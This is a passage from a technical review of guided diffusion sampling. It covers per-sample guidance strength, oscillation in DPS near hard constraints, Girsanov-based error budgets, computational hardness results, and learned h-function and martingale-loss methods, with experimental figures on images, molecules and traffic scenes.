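Normalization changes how the push varies over the run and also makes it the same size for every sample at a given noise level. To isolate the second change, Jaiswal and Farooque recorded the average step size of standard guidance at each noise level, then gave every sample a step of that size in its own guidance direction. This kept the schedule and the mean push the same and changed only how the push was divided among samples.

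With a scale of 2, constraint satisfaction on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.0% to 80.6% for red pixels and from 99.7% to 82.5% for brightness. Across three independently trained classifiers, the drop was between 17.0 and 18.5 percentage points. FID changed by at most 1.2, so image quality did not noticeably improve.

The explanation lies in the formula ∇ log h = ∇h/h. Dividing by h gives a larger push to samples that are unlikely to meet the constraint and a smaller one to those that will probably meet it anyway. In the two-value example at ᾱ = 0.5, consider one sample at the centre of each noisy cluster:

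| | x = −0.71 | x = +0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finishing at +1 (h) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Exact guidance | 2.49 | 0.34 |
| Equal step with the same mean | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The equal step gives the sample on the wrong side little more than half the push it needs, and the other about four times too much. The excess cannot make up for the shortfall.

In this example, h has the same slope at both points, so weighting the equal steps by 1/h while keeping their mean unchanged restores both pushes exactly. In images, the slope also differs between samples. When Jaiswal and Farooque applied the same weighting, it recovered 35% to 46% of the loss for red pixels and 60% to 69% for brightness. They attribute the remaining loss to the variation in slope.

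Equal steps lowered the average satisfaction rate in all 32 configurations tested, by 1.1 to 22.4 points. The loss was smallest for the molecular filter (1.1 to 2.7 points) and modest for the image classes "cat" and "ship" (1.2 to 8.5 points). The direction of the effect is well supported, but the figure of 17 to 18.5 points applies only to two particular constraints at one scale.

This also limits what a schedule can achieve. At high noise, h is close to the base rate for every sample, so a shared step size works almost as well as one chosen for each sample. Once h is near 1 for some samples and near 0 for others, no single step size per noise level suits them all.

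Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, address this by setting the scale from the state of each sample. They compare fixed schedules and intervals to open-loop control, which acts without measuring the result. Their method assumes that the learned conditional distribution is a mixture, with a share π of the true conditional distribution and a share 1 − π of the unconditional one. Removing the unwanted share gives the scale

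λ = r / (r − (1 − π))

where r is the probability of the condition given the noisy sample, divided by its overall probability. For π = 0.9, λ is 1.1 at r = 1, 2 at r = 0.2 and 11 at r = 0.11, so it rises steeply as a sample moves away from the condition. The sampler caps λ to keep it finite.

At the start of a run, r is about 1 for every sample, and near the end it is large for samples that meet a rare condition. The scale is therefore close to 1 at both ends, and guidance is strong only in the middle, without a preset interval. On ImageNet at 512 by 512 pixels, the method clearly outperformed constant classifier-free guidance and was competitive with a fixed interval. Its scale is an extra adjustment to a guidance term that already contains the factor 1/h. It corrects for errors in the conditional model and would be unnecessary if that model were exact.

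### Oscillation near a hard constraint

In the final steps, a sampler with a hard constraint needs strong guidance to remove the remaining violations. Porteous and colleagues show that the usual implementation of DPS cannot converge to the constraint, however small the denoising steps are.

The reason is easiest to see for a single number x that should become 0, with |x| as the loss. The slope of |x| is +1 or −1 everywhere except at 0, so ordinary gradient descent moves by a fixed amount:

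x_new = x − Δ · sign(x)

With Δ = 0.1 and a start at 0.25, the sequence is 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, and it then alternates between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. A smaller Δ makes the oscillation smaller but doesn't stop it. With the loss x², the push would shrink as x approached 0, and the sequence would converge if the step were small enough. If the step were too large, the oscillations would grow without limit.

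DPS behaves like the first case because of its tuned step size. Chung and colleagues take the gradient of the squared mismatch between measurement and prediction, divide it by the mismatch, and multiply it by a constant α, usually between 0.2 and 1. The division cancels the shrinking factor, so the sampler in effect descends the unsquared mismatch, and its guidance steps stay roughly the same length however close the sample is to the constraint.

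A smaller Δ narrows the oscillation in the |x| example but not in DPS, where α stays the same however many steps the run is divided into. In continuous time, the strength of the guidance is inversely proportional to the length of a denoising step. Each update multiplies that strength by the step length, so the length cancels and a run with more steps oscillates just as widely.

Porteous and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional Gaussian data whose standard deviation was 0.22 in each coordinate. The constraint fixed the second coordinate at 1.5, and α was 0.35. Under DPS, samples jumped across the constraint line at every step near the end of sampling. The 10,000 finished samples filled a band extending 0.35 on either side of the line, which is wider than the spread of the data.

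An implicit update removes the oscillation by using the slope at the point where the step ends instead of where it begins:

x_new = x − Δ · sign(x_new)

Starting from 0.25, this gives 0.15, 0.05 and then 0. From 0.05, the only x_new that solves the equation is 0, where |x| has a kink and its slope can take any value between −1 and 1. The update therefore moves a full step of 0.1 when the constraint is farther away than that, and otherwise lands exactly on it.

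In the Gaussian test, the implicit version placed every sample on the line, with the same α and random noise. The first coordinate, which the measurement did not involve, kept its correct distribution. The implicit equation has a simple closed-form solution for Gaussian data, but with a neural network, the posterior mean in the equation depends on the unknown new point, so a sampler would have to solve for that point numerically at each step.

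Oscillation matters more for an exact equality, which allows no deviation, than for a constraint that a range of images can satisfy. Porteous and colleagues also guided a model of handwritten digits toward a chosen digit. Near the end, successive steps pointed in almost opposite directions, yet a classifier still recognised the requested digit with high confidence. The swings were small compared with the range of images that count as that digit.

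### Switching guidance off before the end

Practitioners often avoid the oscillation by switching guidance off for the last part of the run. When Porteous and colleagues did this for the last 100 steps of the digit experiment, the oscillation disappeared, but the remaining mismatch no longer moved toward zero.

Leaving out late guidance has the opposite effect from leaving out early guidance. Without early guidance, exact guidance later on can still bring every sample into C. Without late guidance, nothing prevents a sample from leaving. Suppose guidance is exact down to some noise level and then stops. At that level the samples have density p_t · h/p, where p is the base rate, and each goes on to satisfy the constraint with probability h. The satisfaction rate is therefore

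E[h²] / p = p + Var(h) / p

where the average and the variance are over unguided noisy samples. In the two-value example it is about 78% if guidance stops at ᾱ = 0.5 and 99.8% if it stops at ᾱ = 0.9. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the second point comes roughly 100 steps before the end, so stopping there costs almost nothing.

Stopping guidance early works much worse for an exact equality constraint. If the constraint fixes one coordinate of standard normal data, and guidance stops at ᾱ = 0.9, that coordinate still has a posterior standard deviation of 0.32. The remaining unguided steps will add that much random variation, so almost no sample will meet the equality closely.

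Porteous and colleagues derive the distribution that DPS produces when guidance stops early. It favours a finished sample x in proportion to the average weight that DPS had given to versions of x with noise added up to the level where guidance stopped. This weight already includes the bias that DPS accumulated before the stop. Adding noise can also move an unacceptable sample to points that acceptable samples reach, so the unacceptable sample keeps some positive weight. Early stopping therefore turns a hard constraint into a soft one and adds a second bias.

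### When motion planners apply guidance

Diffusion-based motion planners generate future paths for robots or vehicles and use guidance to steer those paths toward a goal. Planners that differentiate a score of the predicted clean path tend to apply guidance late in denoising, as Ding and colleagues do with their robot controller.

Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, use one traffic model both to plan a car's route and to create dangerous situations for testing other planners. To create these situations, they steer another vehicle with DPS guidance, for example to make it cut in or brake suddenly. They apply the guidance at low noise. To allow enough corrections there, they increase the number of denoising steps from 10 to 20 and place more of them at low noise.

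In 25 selected traffic scenes, one planner's overall driving score fell from 80.5 to 67.3 when a guided vehicle cut in and braked, and another's fell from 84.7 to 54.0. The experiment shows that late guidance can be enough for this task, but not whether it is best, because it was not compared with early guidance. Driving may also be a favourable case, because the model's inputs include the road and the recent movements of nearby vehicles, which narrow the possible paths. The model also generates a new path at every simulation step, so small changes can add up to a lane change.

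For the planner itself, Pal and colleagues avoid DPS because they consider it reliable only near the end of a run. Their alternative first denoises the current path completely. It then adjusts the clean path in small noisy steps that lower the penalty, for example for driving too fast, while keeping the path close to the original. It then adds noise again, at a slightly lower level than before, and repeats the cycle. The fresh noise lets the model repair jitter from the adjustment and revise large-scale choices from earlier cycles. But the method still treats the possible clean paths as Gaussian around one prediction, and Pal and colleagues demonstrate it only on a simple speed target, without measuring collision rates.

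For video generation, *Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) restricts guidance to a middle band of noise levels, chosen by trial on a separate set of examples. Earlier in sampling, the predicted clean video is too unreliable to provide a useful gradient, and later, most of the structure has settled, so corrections achieve little. In Moreira and colleagues' sliding-window experiment on images, guidance also worked best in the middle of the run.

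For DPS, both problems come from the posterior covariance, which is often too large for a reliable gradient early in the run and too small for an effective one later. The best timing therefore depends on what the constraint controls. Guidance has to act before the critical window closes if it selects a kind of output, and has to continue to the last step if it fixes an exact value. If only one kind of image can match an exact measurement, the sampler needs guidance both before the window closes and through the last step.

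## What can be proved about constraint satisfaction

No practical sampler has exact guidance, so a useful guarantee has to allow for some error. Girsanov's theorem, which compares random processes that differ only in their drift, gives such a guarantee by converting the guidance error at each noise level into an upper bound on the share of samples that violate the constraint. The bound is simple to calculate once the error is known. Proving that a trained network keeps the error small enough is difficult, and for some data no fast algorithm can keep it that small.

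### An error budget

Consider two samplers that use the same score and add the same amount of fresh noise. One has exact guidance, so all of its samples finish in C. The other has estimated guidance, which differs from the exact term by a vector e_t(x) at noise level t. The KL divergence between them measures how much more probable a run of the exact sampler is under exact guidance than under the estimate, as a logarithm averaged over such runs. With a perfect score and infinitely small steps, Girsanov's theorem gives

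KL = KL_start + ½ ∫ g(t)² · E‖e_t(x_t)‖² dt

Here g(t)² is the rate at which noising adds variance, the average is over noisy samples from the exact sampler, and KL_start is the KL divergence between the two starting distributions. In discrete form, each denoising step adds about β_t/2 times the mean squared guidance error.

Let q be the satisfaction rate of the approximate sampler, and suppose we record only whether each run finishes in C. Throwing away the rest of the run cannot increase the divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. The exact sampler always finishes in C and the approximate one does so with probability q, so the divergence between these yes/no outcomes is log(1/q). This cannot exceed the KL of the full runs, which means

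q ≥ exp(−KL)

A KL of 0.01 therefore keeps violations below 1%.

On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the β_t add up to about 10, so a guidance error of constant length η gives a KL divergence of about 5η². To keep violations below 1%, η must be at most 0.045. For the guidance that Jaiswal and Farooque learned for the digit 3, 0.045 is 2% of the guidance vector's mean length at t = 100 and 20% at t = 900.

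Their network was much less accurate than that. At the tested noise levels from t = 400 upward, the mean cosine between its guidance and an estimate from 1,000 unguided runs per noisy image was only 0.47 to 0.54. At a cosine of 0.5, the error is at least 87% of the exact guidance's length, however one scales the network's guidance. Yet 94.8% of samples showed a 3 at a guidance scale of 5. Meeting the budget is sufficient for few violations, but real samplers can do well without meeting it.

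The argument also holds for an imperfect score if "exact guidance" means guidance by the h-function of the model's own denoising process. Every run of the exact sampler then still ends in C, and the score error affects only which samples in C appear. If the network instead estimates the h-function of the data, the difference between the two h-functions counts as guidance error. Jaiswal and Farooque express this difference as an integral of the score error multiplied by the slope of h, so score errors contribute little where h is nearly flat.

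### What early and late errors cost

A sampler with no guidance satisfies the constraint at the base rate p, and its KL from the exact sampler is log(1/p), so the bound gives exactly p. To match the exact sampler, guidance must therefore reduce the KL by log(1/p), which is 0.69 in the two-value example and 4.1 for a base rate of 1.7%.

In the two-value example, the log-odds of +1 follow a normal distribution at every noise level, so we can calculate how much of the 0.69 comes from each part of the run. For each part, the table assumes exact guidance in the rest of the run.

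| Noise levels without guidance | KL | Guaranteed satisfaction rate | Actual satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ᾱ below 0.01 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 100% |
| ᾱ below 0.5 | 0.337 | 71% | 100% |
| ᾱ above 0.5 | 0.356 | 70% | 78% |
| ᾱ above 0.9 | 0.004 | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| all | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |

Almost all of the KL divergence comes from intermediate noise levels, between ᾱ = 0.01 and 0.9. The guaranteed rate of constraint satisfaction is fairly close to the actual rate when late guidance is missing, but far too low when early guidance is missing. This is because the KL divergence also includes errors in the proportions of intermediate samples, which later guidance can still bring into C.

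Comparing the approximate sampler with a hybrid avoids this pessimism. The hybrid starts from the approximate sampler's own samples at some level s and uses exact guidance from there. Every hybrid run finishes in C, so only guidance errors below s count toward violations, and the starting term disappears. The average in the formula is now over the hybrid's samples. An early error matters only because it changes where these samples land, possibly moving them to regions where the later estimate is poor.

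A wrong early push can quickly use up the original budget. At ᾱ = 0.01, the DPS push with λ = 100 exceeds the exact one by about 10. A single denoising step then adds about 0.65 to the KL, nearly as much as omitting guidance from the whole run. After ten such steps, the guaranteed satisfaction rate is below 1%, even though DPS pushes toward the only acceptable value. If DPS had pushed equally hard in the opposite direction, the KL would have been about the same, but most samples would probably have violated the constraint. The budget depends on the size of the error, not on whether its direction is harmful.

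### Guarantees for the whole distribution

Guo and colleagues use Girsanov's formula to bound the distance between the sampler's output and the data distribution restricted to C. Their two main lemmas combine to

TV(output, target) ≤ 3/(2p) · TV(model, data) + η · g_max · √T / 2

where TV is the total variation distance, p is a lower bound on the base rate in the data, g_max is the largest value of g, and T is the length of the noising process. They assume that the guidance error is at most η at every point and every noise level.

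The first term reflects errors in the unguided model, and a low base rate magnifies it. In the molecule experiment described earlier, 35.3% of the training data passed the filter, but 54.3% of unguided samples did. The total variation distance between model and data was therefore at least 0.19, so the first term is at least 0.81. A bound that large barely limits how far the proportions of different molecules can be from the correct ones. However, a large first term does not imply constraint violations, because the model's output restricted to C still lies in C.

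Only the second term limits violations. Guo and colleagues derive it from KL through Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.01, this allows 7% violations, while the exponential bound allows only 1%. Their proof of this term also omits KL_start, although the exact process and their algorithm start from different distributions. As explained earlier, that difference is usually small and cannot by itself cause violations.

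A single η for all points is much harder to justify. Near the boundary of C, exact guidance grows without limit as the noise vanishes, and the estimate would have to grow with it. The proof needs only a small mean squared error over samples from the exact guided process, but training measures the error over unguided samples. A region that satisfies the constraint can be up to 1/p times as common among guided samples, so the relevant mean squared error can be up to 1/p times as large as the measured one. Guo and colleagues conjecture that a sufficiently flexible network would be accurate everywhere, which would make the difference between guided and unguided samples unimportant.

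These guarantees do not ensure that a constraint holds with probability one, because a positive error bound, however small, allows some violations. Girsanov's theorem implies a stronger limit for a sampler that runs in continuous time with fresh noise. If the length of the guidance vector is bounded, every set of outputs that has positive probability without guidance also has positive probability with it, so the guidance can make violations extremely rare but cannot rule them out.

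Guo and colleagues prove a second bound in Wasserstein distance, the root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other:

W(output, target) ≤ exp(−ΛT) · W(start) + C · (ε + η + γ)

Here ε is the largest score error, and γ measures how differently the learned and true dynamics stretch small displacements. Λ is the rate at which the dynamics pull nearby samples together. The theorem requires the data to be strongly log-concave at every noise level so that Λ is positive. This means that the log-density curves downward at no less than some fixed rate. Data with several separate clusters don't meet this condition, and wrong early pushes do the most harm on such data.

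The theorem also requires h to be strongly log-concave, which is impossible for a constraint region with an interior, because h approaches 1 throughout the interior as the noise vanishes, and a constant function has no curvature. Ordinary log-concavity is a more realistic assumption, but then the data distribution alone must pull samples together.

Guo and colleagues recommend the Wasserstein bound for rare constraints because, unlike the total variation bound, it contains no explicit division by the base rate. But the base rate still enters through the assumption that the average of h^(−3/2) over guided samples stays below a constant K, on which C depends. The average of 1/h over those samples is exactly 1/p, so K must be at least p^(−3/2), or about 450 for a base rate of 1.7%.

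A small Wasserstein distance does not limit the number of violations either. If a constraint requires samples to lie exactly on a line, they can all miss it by 0.001 while the distance is 0.001. When C has an interior, guidance can add a safety margin by targeting a smaller region whose points all lie at least δ inside C. A sample then has to move farther than δ to violate the constraint, so the violation rate is at most W²/δ², where W is the Wasserstein distance. With W = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is 1%.

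### Accurate classifiers with wrong gradients

All these bounds take the guidance error as given. In classifier guidance, training reduces the error in the predicted label probabilities, while the sampler uses the slope of their logarithm. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves that small errors in the probabilities do not ensure small errors in the slope.

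Their counterexample multiplies the probability from a perfect classifier by 1 + sin(n·x_1)/n, where x_1 is the first coordinate of the noisy sample. This changes the probability by at most a fraction 1/n, but it changes the slope of the log probability by roughly cos(n·x_1), which does not shrink as n grows.

They tested this with 50-dimensional Gaussian inputs and two labels, adding the ripple wherever the true probability of the target label was below 0.7. As n rose from 10 to 1,000, the KL divergence between the true and predicted label distributions fell from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, while the mean squared guidance error stayed near 0.34. The correct guidance has a mean square of about 0.18, so using no guidance would have been more accurate. With a ripple of height 1/√n, the KL divergence still fell, but the mean squared guidance error rose from about 4 to about 300.

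The counterexample shows that a good classification score does not by itself guarantee that the guidance is accurate. It does not prove that a sampler with such a classifier would perform badly. When a sample crosses many ripples, pushes in opposite directions may largely cancel, whereas Girsanov's formula adds up their squares.

Smoothness removes the counterexample. If a function on a line never exceeds ε in size, the square of its slope is at most 2ε times its largest curvature. Limiting the curvature therefore lets a small error in values guarantee a small error in slopes. Sahu and colleagues assume bounded data and a classifier whose first and second derivatives obey limits that the true label probabilities also obey. If its average label KL at some noise level is ε², then, up to logarithmic factors,

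mean squared guidance error ≤ C · d · ε / ((1 − ᾱ_t) · P)

where d is the number of coordinates and P is the probability of the wanted label. They also construct smooth classifiers whose guidance error really is proportional to ε, so the dependence on ε cannot be improved. Halving the guaranteed guidance error takes a fourfold reduction in label KL.

Keeping the violation rate below 1% in the earlier calculation required a mean squared guidance error of about 0.002. For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072), with a label probability of 0.27 and C set to 1, the label KL at high noise would have to be around 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is too small to confirm with any realistic test set. Sahu and colleagues also acknowledge that typical deep networks may not meet some of their smoothness conditions, and they advise choosing a classifier for its smoothness as well as its accuracy.

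### Why rare conditions weaken the bounds

Sahu and colleagues carry the guidance error through to the finished samples. For a guidance scale γ, their bound has the form

KL ≤ C · (ε_score² + γ² · ε_guide² + step error) / P^γ + starting error

The first two terms in the bracket are the accumulated squared errors of the score and the guidance. The step error comes from the finite step size. The starting error shrinks exponentially with the length of the noising process and includes a factor of 1/P^(2γ).

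The KL bound divides by P because training controls the score error over unguided samples, while the guided sampler visits samples that satisfy the condition up to 1/P times as often. At γ = 1 and P = 1.7%, this factor is 59. The bound on ε_guide² contains another 1/P, so a given label error is multiplied by about 3,500 in the final KL bound. At γ = 5, the factor 1/P^γ alone is about 700 million. These are upper limits, reached only if the errors fall mainly on samples that satisfy the condition. But when the condition is rare, the training data contains few such samples, so larger errors on them are plausible.

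For γ above 1, the theorem compares the sampler with an ideal sampler that uses the same exaggerated scale, so a small KL does not mean that the output follows the conditional distribution. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove that classifier-free guidance with an exaggerated scale lowers the average of 1/P(label | sample) over the finished samples, compared with ordinary conditional sampling. The reciprocal gives great weight to samples that hardly resemble the wanted class, since a sample with P(label | sample) = 0.01 counts as 100 in the average.

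The result holds for a broad class of data, but it concerns the average reciprocal of the label probability, which can improve while some individual samples get worse. It is also uninformative for a hard constraint, because every sample from an exact conditional sampler already has a label probability of 1 and the average cannot fall any further.

### A cryptographic barrier

For some data, no fast method can work, even with better training. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable*, assuming that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is quick to compute, but no fast algorithm can find an input that produces a typical output. Cryptography depends on such functions, although nobody has proved that they exist.

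The proof hides a one-way function in the data. Each clean sample encodes a random string of bits, s, together with the output f(s):

- The first group of coordinates holds s. Each bit becomes a large positive or negative number with some Gaussian variation.
- The second group holds f(s). Each coordinate follows a Gaussian restricted to a fine grid, and the bit decides whether the grid points are multiples of a small spacing or lie halfway between those multiples.

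Unguided sampling is easy, since one can choose s at random and compute f(s). Now suppose a measurement reveals the second group with a little noise. Any plausible sample that fits the measurement must contain a string s with the observed output. A fast posterior sampler would therefore invert f quickly, which is impossible by assumption.

The theorem applies to diffusion models only if a network of reasonable size can represent the score at every noise level. The grid makes this possible because it is hidden when the noise is much larger than the grid spacing, and the second group then looks like ordinary Gaussian coordinates. By the time the noise is low enough to reveal the grid, s can already be determined from the first group, so the network can compute f(s) and use it to determine which grid applies. Gupta and colleagues considered a simpler encoding with plain bits, but could not be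 sure that its score would be easy to compute at intermediate noise levels.

The example is an extreme case of a critical window. As the noise falls, the sampler must commit to s before there is any sign that the measured part of the sample fits. Exact guidance exists at every noise level and would lead to the right string, but computing it would amount to inverting f.

The theorem sets a low standard for accuracy. A sampler succeeds if, for 90% of measurements, its samples can be paired with correct ones so that at least 90% of the pairs are within 0.1 of each other. Meeting even this standard takes superpolynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the number of coordinates. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the time is exponential in the number of measurements, and rejection sampling is nearly the best possible method. Running many weighted samples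 in parallel does not avoid the problem, because the number of samples would also have to grow exponentially.

But this worst-case result shows only that hard data distributions exist, not that photographs or molecules are among them. Gupta and colleagues call their own distribution not very "nice" and note that practical samplers seem to do a decent job. They conclude that any positive theory will need assumptions about the data. Porteous and colleagues cite the same theorem when they argue that KL bounds for posterior sampling are often vacuous without strong assumptions.

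The base rate in the construction also shrinks exponentially with the number of measurements. At a base rate of 1.7%, rejection sampling is still feasible, so the theorem does not rule out practical sampling at that rate.

### One measurement can be enough

In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) look for the simplest rewards that make sampling hard. The target density is proportional to the density of clean samples times exp(r(x)), where the reward r is linear or quadratic, and the sampler can query the exact unguided score at any noise level.

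Even a single squared measurement can make accurate sampling computationally hard. The proof uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let each coordinate of a clean sample be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, so that the data are many copies of the two-value example. Each sign assigns a number to one of the two groups. A strong penalty on the squared difference between the group sums then concentrates the target distribution on correct splits. If any exist, they receive at least 200/201 of the probability, so an accurate sampler would find one.

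The partition problem is NP-hard, so a fast sampler for all such cases would give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The unguided score has a simple formula in these cases, so the difficulty comes entirely from the constraint.

However, the numbers in the list may be exponentially large, so the measurement may have to detect an extremely small relative difference. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the strength of the penalty, although Moitra and colleagues doubt that one exists. Exact equality constraints are the limiting case of infinite penalty strength.

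### Exceptions with efficient algorithms

Linear rewards are easy. For a reward r(x_0) = v · x_0, Moitra and colleagues show that the score of the target at each noise level is

v/√ᾱ_t + ∇ log p_t(x + (1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t · v)

The sampler shifts the input to the unguided score and adds a constant, so it doesn't need to estimate an h-function. In the two-value example, the quadratic penalty that DPS handled badly is equivalent to a linear reward, because x_0² is always 1. For λ = 100, the formula replaces the posterior mean tanh(ax) with tanh(ax + 100), which is exact at every noise level.

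A learned score may be too unreliable for this formula. At ᾱ = 0.01 and λ = 100, the formula evaluates the score about 990 units away from x, whereas typical noisy samples have size about 1. This distance is proportional to (1 − ᾱ_t)/√ᾱ_t, a factor that also appears in Tweedie's formula. The factor is largest at the start of a run, when even a mild reward can move the input far outside the network's training data. Moitra and colleagues assume an exact score and leave the effect of score errors open.

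The method extends to quadratic rewards that grow in a few directions, such as a bonus for unusual samples. If L is a matrix with r rows, exp(‖Lx‖²/2) equals the average of exp(z · Lx) over standard normal vectors z with r coordinates. The algorithm therefore draws z from a suitable distribution and then samples with the linear reward z · Lx. Its running time grows exponentially with r, so it is efficient only when r is small, and sampling with quadratic rewards that grow in many directions is still hard.

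Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, prove that posterior sampling with ordinary linear measurements can be done in polynomial time when the data density is log-concave, either everywhere or locally. Langevin dynamics repeatedly moves a sample a little way along the score and adds fresh noise, while keeping the noise level of the target fixed. On its own it can sample the posterior of log-concave data, but it is sensitive to rare, large score errors.

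Xun and colleagues combine Langevin dynamics with a diffusion model and change the target gradually, a procedure called annealing. They then need to bound only the average fourth power of the score error. This is still a stronger requirement than for unguided diffusion, where a bound on the average square is enough.

*Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (2025) drops the assumption about the data's shape and accepts a weaker guarantee. Its method follows the densities

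μ_t(x) ∝ p_t(x) · exp(−R(x))

where R is a convex penalty for misfit with the measurement. DPS applies its loss to the posterior mean, but this method applies R directly to the noisy sample. The score of each μ_t is therefore just the unguided score minus the gradient of R, and no h-function or posterior mean enters the calculation.

The method begins with a warm start that uses Langevin steps to move Gaussian noise toward the measurement, without using the data distribution. This is quick because a Gaussian multiplied by exp(−R) has a single peak. The method then lowers the noise level in p_t slowly enough for further Langevin steps to track the changing target.

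At zero noise the target is the correct posterior, but the samples may not have reached it. Moitra and colleagues point out that the guarantee does not establish closeness in total variation or Wasserstein distance, and that no efficient method could do so without assumptions about the data. The theorem therefore does not bound the violation rate or guarantee that each cluster receives its correct share of samples.

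## Learning the h-function and weighting samples

The bounds on constraint violations don't provide a way to keep the guidance error small. One option is to train a network to predict the h-function itself instead of relying on the posterior mean. Another is sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which keeps a rough guidance term, runs many samples in parallel and weights them to correct for errors in the guidance.

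### Learning h from labelled data

Jaiswal and Farooque train a small network h_θ(x_t, t) on ordinary training data. For each clean sample, a verifier supplies a label y, which is 1 if the sample meets the constraint and 0 if it does not. The training procedure picks a random noise level, adds the right amount of noise and penalises the squared error

(h_θ(x_t, t) − y)²

The network is trained on labels of zero or one, not the correct values of h. But many clean samples can lead to the same x_t, and the output with the lowest average squared error is the average of their labels, which is h. In the two-value example with ᾱ = 0.5, 94% of the noisy samples at x = 1 came from +1, so the best output there is 0.94.

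Any program can serve as the verifier, because training uses its output and not its gradient. The sampler never calls the verifier. At each denoising step, the sampler computes the gradient of log h_θ and adds it to the score, which made generation on CIFAR-10 about 5% slower.

The method is closely related to classifier guidance. A classifier trained on the same noised samples with the usual cross-entropy loss has the same ideal output, and the two performed similarly in Jaiswal and Farooque's tests. They also tried adding two terms to the loss, one for accuracy at zero noise and one for agreement between neighbouring noise levels, but neither helped on handwritten digits. The random seed used for training mattered more. With the basic loss, three networks trained identically except for the seed gave satisfaction rates of 82.2%, 88.2% and 89.8%.

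### Results on molecules and images

The molecular filter from the QM9 experiment shows the trade-off between satisfying a constraint and keeping samples varied. The table gives Jaiswal and Farooque's results for 1,000 molecules per run, averaged over three runs.

| Guidance scale | Molecules that pass the filter | Distinct molecules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unguided) | 54.3% | 98.0% |
| 2 | 88.7% | 92.4% |
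| 10 | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 63.2% |

The filter itself does not force the sampler to repeat molecules. SVDD, a gradient-free method by Li, Zhao and colleagues, reached 96.0% with 97.8% distinct molecules, although in a smaller set of 500. At each denoising step, it draws several candidates for the next sample, applies the verifier to the posterior mean of each and keeps the best. With five candidates, it took about seven times as long per molecule as the base model's standard unguided sampler.

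On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ranking reversed. Guidance with the learned h raised the share of nearly grey images from 7.2% to 60.0%, while SVDD reached only 9.0% with 16 times the sampling compute. Base rates may explain the difference. Five candidates are fairly likely to include both passes and failures when half of all molecules pass, but when only 7% of images pass, all five usually fail and the verifier cannot distinguish between them.

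Training the network for Stable Diffusion took about five minutes and used 30,000 photographs, 6.1% of which were nearly grey. Even at the highest scale, the images matched their text prompts almost as well as before, but 40% still violated the constraint.

A network trained for one constraint can also estimate h more accurately than the general-purpose features of Spectral Guidance, though each constraint requires a new network. Jaiswal and Farooque compared the two on CIFAR-10 by measuring how often a random image that meets the constraint gets a higher estimate of h than one that does not. For red pixels at t = 300, this happened 92% of the time with their network and 85% with Spectral Guidance.

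Separately trained networks can still be combined. If two constraints are independent given the noisy sample, the joint h is the product of their individual h-functions, so the sampler can add their guidance terms. For the molecular filter combined with a requirement that the molecule contain a ring, this raised the joint rate from 39.6% to 78.3%. For two conflicting constraints, distinctly red pixels and low colour saturation, the joint rate rose from 0.5% to 83.4%. The sum is not exact in that case, so other conflicting constraints may not combine as well.

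### Learning h from the model's own runs

Guo and colleagues estimate h without the model's training data, which is useful when the owner keeps that data secret. They run the unguided model many times, record every intermediate sample and label each run by whether it finished in C. They then train the network to minimise the squared difference between its output at each recorded point and the run's final label.

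They call this the martingale loss. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Along an unguided run, h is a martingale that ends at 0 or 1, so the final label is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of h at every earlier point.

The regression is the same as before, but the examples take more computation to produce. Noising can turn each labelled sample into any number of training pairs with almost no computation. A model run takes hundreds of network evaluations, and all its points share one outcome. For a comparable method on handwritten digits, Jaiswal and Farooque needed 5,000,000 evaluations to obtain 5,000 outcomes. At a base rate of 1.7%, only about 85 of those outcomes would be successes.

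### From a good h to a good gradient

Training with squared error does little to prevent errors in the guidance. Suppose the true h at some point is 0.001 and the network outputs 0.01. The squared error is about 0.00008, which barely affects training, but the factor 1/h in the guidance is ten times too small. The slope of the learned h can also be wrong where its value is nearly right, as in Sahu and colleagues' example of a classifier with fine ripples.

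Jaiswal and Farooque's digit experiment shows that the error in h is only loosely linked to the error in the guidance direction. Between t = 400 and t = 900, the typical error in h fell from 0.17 to 0.03, partly because h itself became flatter, but the direction of the guidance did not improve noticeably.

Guo and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the slope. In a short denoising step of length δ, the sample moves by a small drift plus random noise with standard deviation g√δ in each coordinate. If h rises in the direction of coordinate k, then steps that happen to increase that coordinate also tend to increase h. Multiplying the two changes and averaging gives

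∂h/∂x_k ≈ E[Δh · Δx_k] / (g² · δ)

The second network learns the right-hand side by regression, and the sampler divides that network's output by the first network's estimate of h. The method is called the martingale–covariation loss because the continuous-time version of this product is the covariation of h and x.

The true h is unknown, so the changes Δh have to come from the first network. With infinitely small steps, the formula would return the slope of that network's output, including its errors. With finite steps, it returns the slope averaged over a Gaussian about as wide as the step. This averaging largely cancels errors that fluctuate over distances shorter than the step, but broader errors remain. Guo and colleagues expect the two covariations to be close but have no explicit bound on the difference.

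### How well the second network works

On simple targets, learning the slope separately improved accuracy. Guo and colleagues first restricted a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4 to values above 3, which gives a base rate of 16%. The largest gap between the generated and correct cumulative distributions was 0.069 when the sampler differentiated the learned h, and 0.044 with the second network. They describe both as close matches, but the p-values, about 10⁻¹²⁵ and 10⁻⁴⁹, rule out an exact match for either sampler. In two dimensions, the second network reduced the Wasserstein distance to the target from 0.345 to 0.077.

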